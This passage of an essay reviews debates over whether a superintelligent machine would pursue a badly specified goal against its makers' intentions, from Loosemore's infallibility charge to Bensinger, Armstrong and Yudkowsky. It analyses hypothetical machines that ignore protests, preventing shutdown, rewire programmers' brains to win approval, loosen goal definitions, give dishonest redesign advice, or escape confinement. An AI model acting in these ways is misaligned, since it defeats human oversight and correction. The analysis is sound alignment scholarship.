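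Loosemore argued that the compelled machine implicitly believes in its own infallibility, because it acts as though its planner is always right. This inference seems hasty, because a machine that ignores its makers' intentions only because its goal does not mention them would act in exactly the same way, and its behaviour would not show that it believes it is never wrong. To tell the two apart, one would have to look at how the machine treats evidence that the dopamine drip will fail to produce pleasure. A competent maximiser would change its plan at once instead of ignoring that evidence as an overconfident machine would.

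In later comments, Loosemore partly withdrew his claim that such a machine is impossible. He wrote that certain kinds of planning mechanism "absolutely would" produce the crazy behaviour in the scenarios. This did not worry him, because he believed that no machine with such a mechanism would ever become intelligent enough to be dangerous. His case then depends mostly on what happens as the machine develops.

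### How the machine got through its childhood

The 2015 essay develops this argument from a remark in the 2012 article. If the machine defends the drip against all the evidence, Loosemore asks why anyone would suppose that it has ignored "an inconvenient truth on only this one occasion". He thinks it has more probably done so throughout its childhood, in which case he cannot see how it became superintelligent. This version rests on the reasonable assumption that a mind that cannot learn from its mistakes will not become very intelligent, and it does not require a strict logical contradiction.

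A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly the failures would mount up. Suppose a machine must reach 1,000 important conclusions on its way to superintelligence, and each time there is a 1 per cent chance that it reaches a false one and refuses to give it up. Its chance of getting through without a single such failure is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. A machine might survive a few of these failures, but it would be unlikely to outwit humanity while clinging to ten false beliefs about electricity, computers or the people it was trying to defeat.

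This argument is strong against the overconfident machine but much weaker against the machine that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had in mind, because the calculation assumes that the fault is equally likely to appear in every conclusion. A self-improving machine has good reason to find and correct a false belief about electricity, since the belief makes it worse at whatever it is trying to do. That reason does not apply to a badly chosen final goal, because having the goal does not make the machine worse at pursuing it. The machine could have an excellent record of learning from evidence and still have a goal that its makers would be horrified to see it achieve.

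Loosemore could answer that the makers would notice the fault early, since a machine with a crude idea of happiness ought to reveal it, perhaps by sedating a patient when someone asks it to make him comfortable. This is plausible for many faults, and developers who saw it happen would presumably fix the machine before giving it more power. But a maximiser need not show the fault while it is weak. Marcus's computer chose better medicine until it was strong enough for the drip to be worth trying, so its early behaviour would have looked fine. This answers Loosemore's question about why the machine misbehaves on only one occasion, but the answer depends on the machine being a fairly pure maximiser, which he doubted that anyone would build.

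### The charge of anthropomorphism

Defenders of the scenarios often accused their critics of anthropomorphism, or treating the machine as human. Loosemore distinguished two forms of the charge. One was that critics assume a machine's intelligence must resemble ours, and so object to the dopamine drip scenario because they would not have reasoned that way themselves. The other was that they assume a machine will automatically share human morals.

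Loosemore rejected both for the same reason. His complaint, as he put it in 2015, was that the machine pursued its plan while knowing that it was prone to errors and that the plan was almost certainly one of them. This would be inconsistent in a machine with any values, including one that cared only about paperclips. He had not accused the machine of cruelty or of breaking any moral rule. He later added that he called it dumb because its goal system would constantly produce incoherent behaviour, not because it disagreed with him about values.

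Loosemore is right that an argument from consistency need not assume human values, so the accusation that his does is unfair to its general form. The argument runs into difficulty when he applies it to the dopamine drip, because the evidence that the drip is an error consists of what the programmers intended and what people mean by happiness. That evidence would be overwhelming to a person who wants to do what the programmers meant, but to a machine whose goal is to raise dopamine levels, it is information about some people who may try to interfere. Even without assuming that the machine shares our morals, Loosemore assumes that it measures its success by its makers' intentions, and getting a machine to do that is a large part of the value-loading problem.

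Loosemore also objected to definitions of intelligence that depart from ordinary language. He accused Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who had proposed a formal account of intelligence, of replacing the everyday meaning of the word with one that let a fanatical optimiser count as intelligent. He thought any definition should start from what seven billion human beings already do. Bostrom's definition, which treats intelligence as skill at prediction and planning, is open to the same objection.

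Most people would probably agree that a machine which puts everyone on a drip lacks something we expect of an intelligent person. A LessWrong commenter suggested dropping the disputed word and asking whether a machine could be "superclever" without being "superwise". Nobody thought the Maverick Nanny was wise. Loosemore believed that a machine could not become clever enough to be dangerous without also acquiring the judgement that would stop it, while his opponents thought it could. They disagreed about a factual question, how minds work, and redefining intelligence would not settle it.

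Loosemore extended the argument to Omohundro's drives. He said a machine would pursue efficiency so fanatically only if it obeyed the doctrine and also had efficiency at the top of its list of priorities, which he called an arbitrary assumption. But Omohundro's robot saves energy so that it can play more chess, not because efficiency is a goal in itself. Moving efficiency down a list would therefore not stop the behavior. The designers would have to change the robot's goal, for example by limiting how much chess is worth playing. That may be possible, and Omohundro wanted designers to take precautions of some kind.

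### The machine that redesigns itself

Loosemore ended by predicting that even the worst-designed machine would make itself safe. He expected that a Canonical Logical AI, if anyone built one, would discover the contradiction in its own design and replace the doctrine of logical infallibility with a design that took as much context into account as possible. It would turn itself into his preferred kind of system, a swarm relaxation intelligence, in which many weak constraints settle together. It would also put the code that checks its plans against its makers' intentions in the most secure place it could find.

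The 2015 essay has a more believable account of how this correction might happen. The developers would have the machine help redesign itself long before they gave it access to any "dopamine bottles". The machine would tell them that its reasoning engine was unstable and recommend a better one. Loosemore stressed that it would do this because it predicted that it would otherwise become more unstable, not out of concern for human values. He thought this was the worst case, since machines of the canonical type would probably never become intelligent enough to have that conversation. He blamed the field's loyalty to that design for the absence of AGI after nearly sixty years of research.

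Loosemore's prediction that the machine would correct itself is hard to reconcile with the doctrine of logical infallibility. A machine that could not question its own conclusions would have trouble recognizing that its reasoning was faulty. A machine that was only compelled to act on its conclusions could see the fault but would need a motive to repair it. Loosemore's proposed motive is avoiding instability, which is a sensible aim for almost any machine.

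A machine that repairs its reasoning in order to work better has no obvious reason to change its goal. Marcus's computer would accept a new design that made fewer mistakes about chemistry and human behaviour. But like the realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues described, it would judge any redesign by its present goal. A design that let the makers' intentions override that goal would score badly, because the makers would forbid the dopamine drip. In the 2015 essay, Loosemore describes the authority of the checking code as a "side effect" of the move to a more stable design, but he doesn't explain why stability would require it.

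The developers might insist on it. In the 2015 version they are still in charge, and they could accept the machine's advice about its reasoning engine while adding whatever checks they wanted. The outcome would then depend on whether they knew what to check for, and whether the machine gave them honest advice about a change that could make it lose its goal.

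## The reply that the machine would know and not care

Loosemore expected a badly designed machine to help its developers repair it. Rob Bensinger had already argued in "The genie knows, but doesn't care", his 2013 reply to Loosemore's 2012 article, that such help would come too late. Developers write a machine's first goals before it is clever enough to advise them, and once it is clever enough, it judges every proposed repair by the goals it already has. Most later replies to Loosemore build on Bensinger's essay.

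### Bensinger's genie

The essay opens with a man who summons a superintelligence, asks it to fulfil his values, and soon finds himself standing in a heap of ashes. He reasons that a superintelligence could not be too stupid to understand him or too weak to do what he asked, and that it cannot hate him because nobody built it to. He can think of no other explanation, so he concludes that the disaster is impossible.

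The wisher has overlooked the possibility that the genie understood him and didn't care. Bensinger thinks people miss this because genies that ruin wishes in stories are usually tricksters or bunglers. A real machine, if it responded to wishes at all, would do so in whatever way best suited its own values. In the expected utility formula, understanding the wish improves the machine's predictions, P, but does not change its utility function, U.

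Humans are an example of this. Natural selection shaped our desires by favouring those that led to surviving descendants, but people who learn this do not usually stop using contraception. Vaniver, a LessWrong commenter, used this comparison against Loosemore in 2015. The comparison is imperfect, since evolution has no intentions and cannot protest, but it shows that an intelligent creature can know where its motives came from and keep them anyway.

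Another commenter reversed the example by imagining a programmer who gets a plus or minus sign wrong while building a killer robot and produces a pacifist. Its owners could truthfully tell it that they had meant it to destroy a village, and nobody would expect it to see its mistake and start shooting. If intelligence doesn't make this robot adopt its makers' intentions, it is hard to see why intelligence would make the Maverick Nanny adopt those of its own makers. Loosemore could reply that his argument never depended on the intentions being good, but he would then have to call the pacifist robot incoherent too.

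### Three routes to a friendly machine

Someone who accepts all this may still think that if the machine will understand what people mean, its makers can easily program it to do what they mean. Bensinger quotes an objector who proposes telling a paperclip machine to "make paperclips in the way that I mean". Bensinger calls this approach route A, in which the programmers solve the general problem of meaning, build a machine that follows the real meaning of its instructions, and then tell it to satisfy their preferences. In route B, they solve the general problem of preference and program the machine to find out what people want and provide it. In route C, they work out human preferences themselves and write them into the code.

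Bensinger listed seven problems with relying on route A:

1. The programmers have to write the code that makes the first version understand them. They cannot just tell it to start understanding, because it may not understand that instruction.
2. Meaning may be thousands of separate problems, if brains store different kinds of content in different ways.
3. A machine may need to know a good deal about people's values before it can work out what they mean, so route A may contain route B.
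4. Even if the two problems are separate, meaning may be the harder one. Language might be messier than values, or more entangled with culture.
5. Even if meaning is easier, it may still be extremely difficult. No simple set of conditions captures what a sentence means, and human concepts are neither stable nor consistent.
6. A machine that understands an instruction may still carry it out badly. A responsible answer to a request depends on goals that the speaker has not mentioned, and the machine may not value those.
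7. Nobody can ask a superintelligence what code to build it with.

The first five points concern the difficulty of making a machine understand people, and Bensinger mostly says only that this may be hard. He had no working system to examine, and these points would be much weaker if engineers could make a machine understand people well without first solving any general problem of meaning. The sixth would still apply, because it concerns what a machine does with an instruction it has understood. The seventh depends on the order of events.

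### The seed and the superintelligence

Bensinger thought the seventh problem caused the most confusion. Programmers write the code of the seed AI, which lacks an excellent understanding of human beings, but people imagine instructing the finished superintelligence, which has one. The programmers put their own imperfect grasp of human values into the seed AI's utility function, and that function still determines what the machine does long after the machine understands those values better than they do.

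An obvious way around this is to instruct the seed to replace its original values with friendly ones as soon as it is smart enough to know what "friendly" means. Bensinger replies, "The clever hack that makes further Friendliness research unnecessary is Friendliness." Programmers would have to write this instruction in code too. The seed does not already know what they have in mind, so they must give it criteria for recognising friendliness, and it will turn itself into whatever meets them. If one criterion is slightly wrong, so is the result. Programmers who could write code that made a machine care about their true intentions would not need this instruction.

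He gave three reasons to expect that powerful machines would come before anyone knew how to make them friendly. First, far more people were working on making AI capable than on making it friendly. Second, intelligence helps with nearly every goal and friendliness with hardly any, so a slightly defective machine is more likely to keep its intelligence than its friendliness. Third, a clumsy program can improve by small steps because it can soon test which of its ideas work, but it has no comparable way to check its answers to moral dilemmas. Bensinger added that a half-good machine editing its own morality is at least as likely to become 40 per cent good as 60 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with goal preservation, which would lead a competent half-good machine to stay about half good.

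A commenter on Loosemore's 2015 essay described a possible exception to the point about timing. Engineers would build a machine that models the world but has no motive to do anything with the model. They would then search the model for the concept they wanted, such as coherent extrapolated volition, and make that the machine's goal. The commenter thought it might be easier to confine such a machine than to make one friendly from the start, because confinement works if any one of several barriers holds, while friendliness fails if any one element is wrong.

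Readers of Bensinger's essay had argued about a similar plan, in which people ask a confined machine how to build a friendly one and check its answer before using it. A sceptic replied that a machine able to answer would understand its questioners well enough to predict what they would do with each answer. If it had goals of its own, it would give the answer that served those goals. A defender of the plan said the machine might care only about something internal, such as producing a proof that a computer can check.

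Both plans get the order right, since the machine understands people before anyone gives it a goal that depends on that understanding. But both need the machine to be harmless until then, which is the same difficulty Bostrom found in motivational scaffolding. Bensinger's argument therefore rules out relying on the judgement of a superintelligence that already has a bad goal and the power to pursue it, but not using the understanding of a machine that has no such goal yet.

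### A plan worth 10 and a protest worth nothing

The discussion of Loosemore's 2015 essay covered the same arguments in more detail. Both sides lost patience at times, and when Yudkowsky called Loosemore an idiot, LessWrong readers heavily downvoted the comment.

One commenter imagined programmers who tell a machine to maximise benevolence, as defined by code named B001. The machine grows far cleverer than they are and realises they would have preferred a different definition, B002. The commenter asked why a machine programmed to maximise B001 would then rewrite itself to maximise B002.

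An example with invented numbers shows why it would not. Suppose B001's function scores the dopamine drip at 10 and stopping at 0. A second machine's function also takes account of what its makers want. It scores the drip at 10 if they approve and −100 if they object, and scores stopping at 0 either way. Both machines start out believing that the makers probably approve, and both revise that belief as the protests come in.

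| Probability that the makers object | Value of the drip under B001 | Value of the drip to the second machine | Value of stopping, for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45 | 0 |
| 99% | 10 | 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 100 = −98.9 | 0 |

Both machines learn the same thing from the protests and are equally ready to admit that they misjudged their makers. The second machine stops, but the first carries on because near certainty that the makers object changes neither the 10 nor the 0. The table leaves out the chance that the makers will interfere, which would matter to the first machine only as an obstacle.

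The first machine has raised its estimate from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, so it is not overconfident. It fits the doctrine's other reading, in which the machine is compelled. Its beliefs are consistent, because "my makers object to the drip" and "the drip scores 10" can both be true.

Loosemore's 2013 version is harder to answer, because the makers check the machine's description of its goal against its goal code and find that the two agree. If the description is accurate, the code cannot prescribe an action that violates every part of that description. If the code does prescribe such an action, the makers' check must have missed something. Loosemore was right that his assumptions do not fit together, but B001 does not require all of them. It requires only that the makers were mistaken about their code, as programmers often are.

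A different commenter compared a fixed utility function to a faulty arithmetic routine. The machine in this example learns everything else for itself but has to do sums, and check them, with built-in code that contains a bug. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a machine that builds bridges would notice them falling down and have every reason to replace the routine. A B001 machine would get no comparable sign of anything it counts as a failure.

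### What Loosemore's critics proposed to call it

The commenter who had rewritten the Nanny's answer said that the machine would not ignore the protests. Loosemore replied that this contradicted the commenter's own statement that it would go ahead despite them. The commenter then clarified that the machine would listen to and understand the protests, even if they had no effect on what it did.

In response, Loosemore listed the evidence such a machine would disregard: people's screams, their begging, and their patient explanations that dopamine is only a small part of what they mean by happiness. He wrote that any working programmer would treat such a large mismatch as a sign that the planning mechanism had failed, and would want the machine to shut down for debugging.

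The screams are evidence that the plan conflicts with the words "maximise human happiness". If the machine's goal is to make those words true in their ordinary sense, it has excellent reason to think its planner has failed. If its goal is B001, the words are only a label the programmers attached to the code, and the screams show that the label was inaccurate. Even a machine that counted ordinary feelings might go ahead despite the screams because, as his critic pointed out, it would weigh a few seconds of great unhappiness against extreme happiness until the end of the universe.

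Another participant suggested that Loosemore's real target was "value infallibility or goal infallibility", and gave two examples. One machine's goal is to make human brain chemistry resemble a state recorded in its training data. It might accept advice about chemistry, but nobody could persuade it that it had misread its goal, because statements about human rights or true happiness are not about brain chemistry. The other machine's goal is to do whatever its programmers say will make people happy. It could misunderstand them, accept a correction and change its behaviour, but no argument would convince it that it should listen to all of humanity instead.

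These names identify the disagreement better than "logical infallibility" does, but they still suggest that the machine judges its goal to be correct, which would require some further standard. A machine of the first kind has no such standard, so it does not believe its goal is infallible, just as a thermostat does not believe that 20 degrees is the right temperature.

### Programs execute their code

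A defender of Loosemore asked which AI these critics were talking about. Whether a machine holds on to a goal against all evidence depends on its architecture, and the critics seemed to be generalizing from one architecture to all of them. The reply was that their claim amounted to "programs execute their code". A machine that can change what it values must use some procedure to do so, and that procedure is its real, fixed value. If it can revise the procedure, whatever governs the revisions is fixed instead. If it can rewrite everything, nobody can be confident about what it will do.

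Loosemore's defender replied that a paperclip machine that crashes has also executed its code, yet nobody says it had the goal of crashing. This seems right, and it means the slogan proves less than the critics wanted. The slogan does rule out a spirit inside the machine that reads the code and decides whether to obey. But it cannot show that a real machine would lack a safe mode for when its plans conflict with its makers' statements, because a machine entering that mode would be executing its code too.

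Loosemore also asked why his opponents let evidence overturn a machine's instrumental goals but not its final ones. He called the distinction "pretty artificial" and said that if only final goals caused the trouble, designers could make friendliness an instrumental goal. When someone asked what the final goal would then be, he suggested a long, vague and generous statement of what friendliness involves, with warnings against going to extremes, although he did not think that goals written as sentences would work. The questioner said this came close to telling the machine to "do it right".

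A machine revises an instrumental goal when it finds that the goal no longer serves a higher one. If friendliness were instrumental, it would therefore depend on the higher goal, and the original question would arise again about that goal. Loosemore preferred to give no goal a special status and to have many constraints stabilize one another. His proposal describes a different kind of machine and doesn't show that a machine with a final goal contradicts itself.

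### Whether the machine meant well

The argument over Muehlhauser's word "benevolence" spread to other descriptions of the machine. A LessWrong commenter called nshepperd objected when Loosemore wrote that the Nanny had good intentions. nshepperd argued that wanting to make people happy is different from wanting to do what is good, and that a machine that wants only the first has very bad intentions. Another commenter tried to settle the matter by saying that the programmers had good intentions and the machine did not. Loosemore answered that he was using ordinary language, and pointed out that the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with risks from AI, had published an article that same day called "Artificial Intelligence: The Danger of Good Intentions". nshepperd thought the institute was wrong to use the phrase too.

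Loosemore had the stronger argument about wording. People who warned about these machines did describe them as well-meaning, and a reader who took that literally would find the machines' behaviour baffling. But carelessly calling a machine well-meaning does not give it good goals. For similar reasons, Omohundro's reported agreement about the doctrine shows little. He could have agreed that his chess robot would go on playing chess whatever its makers said, without agreeing that it would think itself incapable of error.

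Critics also questioned Loosemore's assumption that the makers had done their best and included every obvious safeguard. One commenter compared this to studying aeroplane crashes while assuming that the engineers had already made every obvious improvement, and said it would be more useful to look for the underlying principles and draw up checklists. Another noted that Yudkowsky had called the problem hard but not insoluble, and that many safeguards look obvious only after someone has noticed the failure they prevent. On this view, the scenarios were part of how programmers find out what doing their best involves.

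### Armstrong's chocolate bars

One reader thought the two sides had different ideas of what a goal is. One side assumed that a goal comes with all its detail, as if the programmers had said "make humans happy" and attached a petabyte of data defining happiness. The other side thought of a goal as an outline that the machine fills in by investigating or asking. The B001 example answers Loosemore only if the goal is fully detailed. If the goal leaves something open, the machine has to get the missing detail from somewhere, and its general knowledge is the obvious source.

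A supporter of Loosemore made this argument using the example of a machine told to build a hotel. The instruction does not specify whether the hotel should be a few nanometres wide or tall enough to reach orbit, so the machine must consult what it knows about hotels and the people who want them before it can begin. The supporter concluded that a machine that interprets everything else sensibly would need special programming to be stupid about this one thing.

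Stuart Armstrong's *Learning values versus learning knowledge* (2016) explains how a machine might be selectively stupid without anyone programming it to be. He uses the concept of a chocolate bar, which is hard to define but easy to learn. A machine that dealt with people would learn it well, because an accurate concept would help it understand their requests. Suppose its programmers then give it the goal "create chocolate bars", with an incomplete definition that it must finish itself. An accurate definition is no longer purely to its advantage, because a looser one would make the goal easier to achieve.

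Armstrong expected such a machine to end up with two concepts. It would use "chocolate bar" for whatever was easiest to make within the original definition, perhaps any collection of more than one atom. It would also keep a private concept, which he called "Schocolate bar", for the things that people eat, because knowing about those would still be useful. He compared this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The programmers had asked for the easiest thing to make that fit their definition, though they thought they had asked for chocolate.

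Loosemore replied that Armstrong had set up the example to fail. He argued that all definitions are incomplete, yet people manage very well with them and do not usually exploit every gap, as a teenager might by claiming to have taken out the rubbish because the wastebasket in their own room is empty. Another critic asked why a machine willing to loosen its definition would not tamper with its own reward directly. Anyone who had built a working machine, the critic argued, would already have had to solve reward tampering, and the solution might well stop the machine from loosening its definition too.

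Whether Armstrong's prediction holds depends on how the machine completes the definition. The machine will behave as he says if it may choose any completion consistent with the definition and scores itself by the one it chooses. But a machine that treats "chocolate bar" as a question of fact about what its programmers meant gains nothing by choosing an easy answer. Similarly, the value learner in Dewey's formula gains nothing by drugging its makers if it regards a drugged answer as no evidence. Armstrong showed that the first kind of machine is easy to build by accident, but not that every learning machine is of that kind.

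Armstrong's critics also questioned whether his assumptions were fair. People who worry about superintelligence often assume that it could talk its way out of confinement. The critics said that a machine with that much skill with language could also use it to interpret its instructions, and that a machine too weak to understand "chocolate" would be weak enough to confine. Armstrong agreed that a skilled machine could interpret its instructions this way but denied that it necessarily would. Something has to make the machine use its knowledge honestly to carry out the request, and nobody had proposed a way to program that.

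The critics answered that this gap exists only if designers put it there. One of them compared a goal system separated from the machine's knowledge to a car whose wheels fall off when the driver presses a dashboard button. An engineer could build such a car, but it would take extra effort for no reason. Armstrong argued that the gap arises because a new machine does not yet understand language, so its programmers must write its goals before the symbols in them mean anything to it. He added that connecting the goal to the knowledge would not be enough, because the labels in the goal must also come to mean what the programmers intend.

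Someone proposed changing the goal to making things that as many people as possible understand to be chocolate bars. Armstrong objected that this replaces one phrase in ordinary language with another, which the machine might also be able to manipulate, for instance by changing what people understand.

The critics were right that a sealed-off goal is a design choice and that nobody had shown it to be the natural one. But joining the two systems is also a choice, and the programmers would still have to make the machine pursue the chocolate that people eat, because its single store of knowledge would contain both of Armstrong's concepts. In 2016 nobody could say how difficult this would be, because nobody had a machine that already contained the concepts.

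Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI risk, wrote in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015) that after long discussions in a Facebook group on AI safety he had finally understood Loosemore's point and thought it important. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *New essay summarizing some of my latest thoughts on AI safety* told Sotala that he had understood the point but was now making the same mistake, because the machine would understand the intent behind the words.

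### What intelligence has to include

A machine that knows what its makers want and ignores it can still seem too limited to count as superintelligent. Readers accused Loosemore of protecting his conclusion by definition, as in the "no true Scotsman" fallacy. He replied that someone can deny that a sea slug bit off a swimmer's leg without redefining "sea slug", because the animal's mouth is too soft to go through bone. He believed his objection to the Nanny was of the same kind, because a mind so bad at handling context could not do the other things its inventors said it could.

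This is a fair defence of the form of his argument. Its success depends on whether the machine is bad at handling context, and a B001 machine might handle it superbly. It could use context to get the drip installed, by predicting every objection, knowing which people would be most upset and choosing its words to calm them.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) brought the definition of intelligence back into the dispute without claiming that the machine contradicts itself. In "Existential risk from AI and orthogonality", they examined an argument with two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control of it. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. They held that the first premise needs general intelligence, the broad kind that humans have, while the second needs only instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means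 to a given end. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow, and if it keeps one meaning, at least one premise is false.

Müller and Cannon's argument is more careful than Loosemore's appeal to ordinary usage. A person with general intelligence can ask whether a goal is worth having, and sometimes gives it up. If only a machine with this ability could escape human control, its goals may not stay as its programmers set them. Müller and Cannon still accepted that instrumentally intelligent systems could do very significant damage if people designed or used them badly, but they did not attribute that danger to superintelligence.

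A reply can draw on Bensinger's essay. He thought an intelligence explosion needed only a machine that was good at programming good programmers, and a superb programmer need not be a good moral philosopher. If skill at programming, strategy and persuasion is enough to take control away from people, both premises require only instrumental intelligence. A defender of Bostrom could add that the machine might well assess whether its goal is worth having by checking how well that goal scores under its present utility function.

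Müller and Cannon could reasonably object that this is a poor imitation of what people do when they reconsider their lives. In 2015, a LessWrong commenter raised a related possibility, asking whether a machine driven to find the truth would come to care about actual benevolence. It would certainly find out what benevolence is, but it would change its goal on that account only if it also wanted its goals to match the truth. Someone would have to give it that further motive, unless Hume was wrong about motivation.

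### What remains of the charge

In the abstract of his AAAI paper, Loosemore called the whole class of scenarios "logically incoherent". The B001 machine is a counterexample because its beliefs are consistent, it learns from evidence, and it does what its function specifies.

The example doesn't show that anyone would build such a machine. A commenter who had worked on numerical optimisation offered some evidence from practice. The mathematician George Dantzig once tried to calculate the best diet for losing weight, and the solution called for 500 gallons of vinegar. This was perfect for the problem as he had stated it, and his wife Anne could laugh it off. The commenter worried about systems that act before anyone can catch such an error, such as high-speed trading programs. Dantzig's calculation involved no understanding of diets, so it illustrates a misstated goal rather than a machine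 that knows better. But it does show that competent people can misstate a goal and discover the mistake only when they see the answer.

A supporter of Loosemore drew the opposite lesson from the history of software. He argued that newer programs crash less often and have fewer unexpected side effects than older ones such as Windows 95. Engineers who could not prevent a machine from killing everyone over a trivial request, he said, would also be unable to build one that could take over the world. His opponent answered that the engineers at Chernobyl had been clever enough to build a nuclear reactor but had not made it safe. Manufacturers improve ordinary software after they discover its failures, but they might not have time to do so with a machine that improved itself very quickly.

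In a later LessWrong discussion, the commenter TAG restated Loosemore's case as the design claim that no sensible machine would use one set of meanings to interpret commands and another to act in the world. TAG argued that without that division, there was no reason to think disaster likely. The other commenter replied that disaster did not have to be likely. If 99 out of 100 workable designs were perfectly safe, for reasons like Loosemore's, and the remaining one led to catastrophe, it would still be sensible to find out in advance which one it was.

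## Designs that make a machine check its goal

Yudkowsky had begun looking for a safe design long before Loosemore accused him of assuming an unsafe one. His 2001 study *Creating Friendly AI* described a machine that would treat its own goal as possibly mistaken. An ordinary goal system can discover that a subgoal doesn't serve its main goal, but Yudkowsky wanted one that could also overcome its programmers' mistakes about the main goal itself. Loosemore wanted the same ability but expected to get it from a very different kind of machine.

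### Programmers' statements as evidence

The machine in the 2001 study pursues Friendliness, but it treats the description of Friendliness in its code as a hypothesis rather than a definition. The description may be wrong, just as an astronomer's description of a planet may be wrong. Yudkowsky called this "external reference semantics" and compared it with two alternatives. A machine that tries to achieve whatever is stored under the label "Friendliness" can replace the contents with something easier. A machine that tries to achieve the present description has no reason to replace it, but will resist programmers who want to improve it. Yudkowsky's machine tries to achieve the thing described, so it gains nothing by rewriting the description or protecting it, since neither makes the description true.

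What the programmers say then counts as evidence. In his worked example, the machine is 90 per cent confident that some action is Friendly. It knows that the programmers usually comment, sometimes say nothing and occasionally make mistakes. It divides 100,000 possible worlds as follows:

| | Programmer says "Friendly" | Programmer says "unFriendly" | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
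| The action is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

If the programmer says "Friendly", only the first column remains possible, and the machine's confidence that the action is Friendly rises to 72,000 ÷ 72,100, or 99.86 per cent. If the programmer says "unFriendly", the probability that the action is unFriendly rises from 10 per cent to 99.9 per cent. Silence raises the machine's confidence that the action is Friendly slightly, to 95 per cent, because programmers are more likely to speak up about a bad action. A programmer can therefore reverse a strong opinion with one sentence, which is how Loosemore thought any intelligent machine should respond to a protest.

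The machine also has a reason to keep listening to its programmers. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being correct, the plan has only an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly. Cutting them off would make it harder to find out what the description had missed. The machine can work this out without knowing what they would have said. It accepts corrections because it is uncertain about its goal, and needs no separate rule telling it to. Yudkowsky thought such a rule would be easy to exploit.

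Yudkowsky warned that attaching probabilities to goals was not enough to make a machine safe. If the programmers give each goal a number and write a rule that changes the numbers when certain events occur, the machine may pursue those events. He wrote that "calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one." His own design is also circular, since the machine believes that the programmers understand Friendliness partly because they have told it so. He considered this circularity real but not fatal. Still, as with Dewey's formula, the programmers must get the rule for interpreting evidence roughly right before the machine can correct anything else.

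### Rewiring the programmers before asking them

The 2001 study illustrates these points with four short dialogues. In each, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The first AI has a fixed goal and ignores his protests. The second has a higher goal of maximising his satisfaction with its goal system, so it abandons the copies and prepares to rewire his brain. The third treats his latest statement as a better guide to what a sane version of him would want. It agrees to change its goal, but it transformed the American Midwest while they were talking. The fourth remembers that it has been wrong about its goals before. It reasons that a ten-second delay would do much less harm than destroying the Midwest by mistake, so it asks him first.

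Yudkowsky used the second dialogue's idea again in 2011, in a passage that Loosemore quotes. He agreed that it would be "an extremely good idea" for a machine to compare its code with its programmers' intentions. But he argued that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with the code might satisfy them more by rewiring their brains than by changing the code. Programmers could try to code an instruction to "Do What I Mean", but they could make mistakes in that code too.

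Loosemore used the term "checking code" for the part of the machine that makes this comparison. He imagined the machine planning to put a smiley shape into every molecule and consulting its programmers. When they said no, it decided to abduct them and rewire their brains so that they would say yes. He asked why the machine, if it was supposed to check before acting, rewired them without asking first. He took Yudkowsky's answer to be that rewiring was more efficient, and replied, as he did to Omohundro, that efficiency need not outrank every other constraint.

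The answer to his question depends on how the programmers write the check. Suppose the machine scores outcomes by the programmers' satisfaction, and an honest correction would produce 90 units while rewiring them would produce 100. It would choose rewiring for the higher score, even if it gives no weight to efficiency, and asking first would only give the programmers a chance to escape. If the check is instead a condition on acting, no plan may go ahead until the programmers, as they are now, have approved it. This rules out rewiring them, because they would not approve it.

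Loosemore is right that the second kind of check is possible and that Yudkowsky's example does not defeat it. Programmers would still have to define approval and decide whether a very persuasive conversation counts as asking for approval or as a plan that itself needs approval. They would also have to make the approval condition part of the machine's goal, or the machine would look for a way around it.

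The same distinction matters in later work on whether a machine would let people switch it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that expects to do better with the button unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad notes that some natural responses to the theorem reject this assumption. A machine that objected to interfering with people's decisions, whatever the results, would likewise have a reason not to tamper with its programmers' brains.

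In the LessWrong discussion of his 2015 essay, Loosemore described how the check might work. The machine would determine whether each plan gave people choices or forced something on them. If it forced something on them, the machine would predict how people would react and consult a sample of them before going further. The dopamine drip and the happy jars would both fail this test immediately.

A commenter replied that this left the hardest part unsolved, because the machine would need the human concept of force. Most people would count psychological manipulation as forceful, even if it consisted only of text on a screen. The machine's concept might match ours in every case anyone had tried but differ in cases that mattered. Its programmers would have to find the right concept among a huge number of unfamiliar ones, and their approval of the machine's plans would mean nothing unless the machine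 first translated those plans into terms they understood. Yudkowsky had raised much the same difficulty about smiles.

### How swarm relaxation settles on a decision

Loosemore's reply relied on his preferred design, swarm relaxation. In this design, unlike in a Canonical Logical AI, an atom may have no clear meaning of its own. It contains active machinery, and what the system represents depends on the interactions among many atoms. Links between atoms act as weak constraints. Each favours certain combinations of atoms, but the others can outweigh it. The atoms keep changing until they satisfy the constraints as well as they can. Loosemore expected motivation to work in the same way as thought, so that no single statement of the goal would control the machine. He took the approach from 1980s research on neural networks, and said that the world's roughly seven billion people were already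 swarm relaxation intelligences.

A toy network shows the process. Its atoms have much clearer labels than Loosemore would expect in a real system, and the strengths are invented.

| Constraint | Strength |
|---|---|
| "The drip gives pleasure" supports "people will be happy" | +4 |
| "People will be happy" and "use the drip" support each other | +3 |
| "People object" opposes "people will be happy" | −8 |
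| "The plan uses force" opposes "use the drip" | −5 |

An atom adds up the strengths of its links to atoms that are on. It switches on if the total is above zero and off otherwise.

1. At first, the machine knows only that the drip gives pleasure. "People will be happy" receives 4 and switches on.
2. "Use the drip" then receives 3 and switches on as well.
3. People object, and the machine recognises that the plan uses force. Both facts switch on.
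4. "Use the drip" now receives 3 − 5 = −2 and switches off.
5. "People will be happy" receives 4 − 8 = −4 and switches off too.

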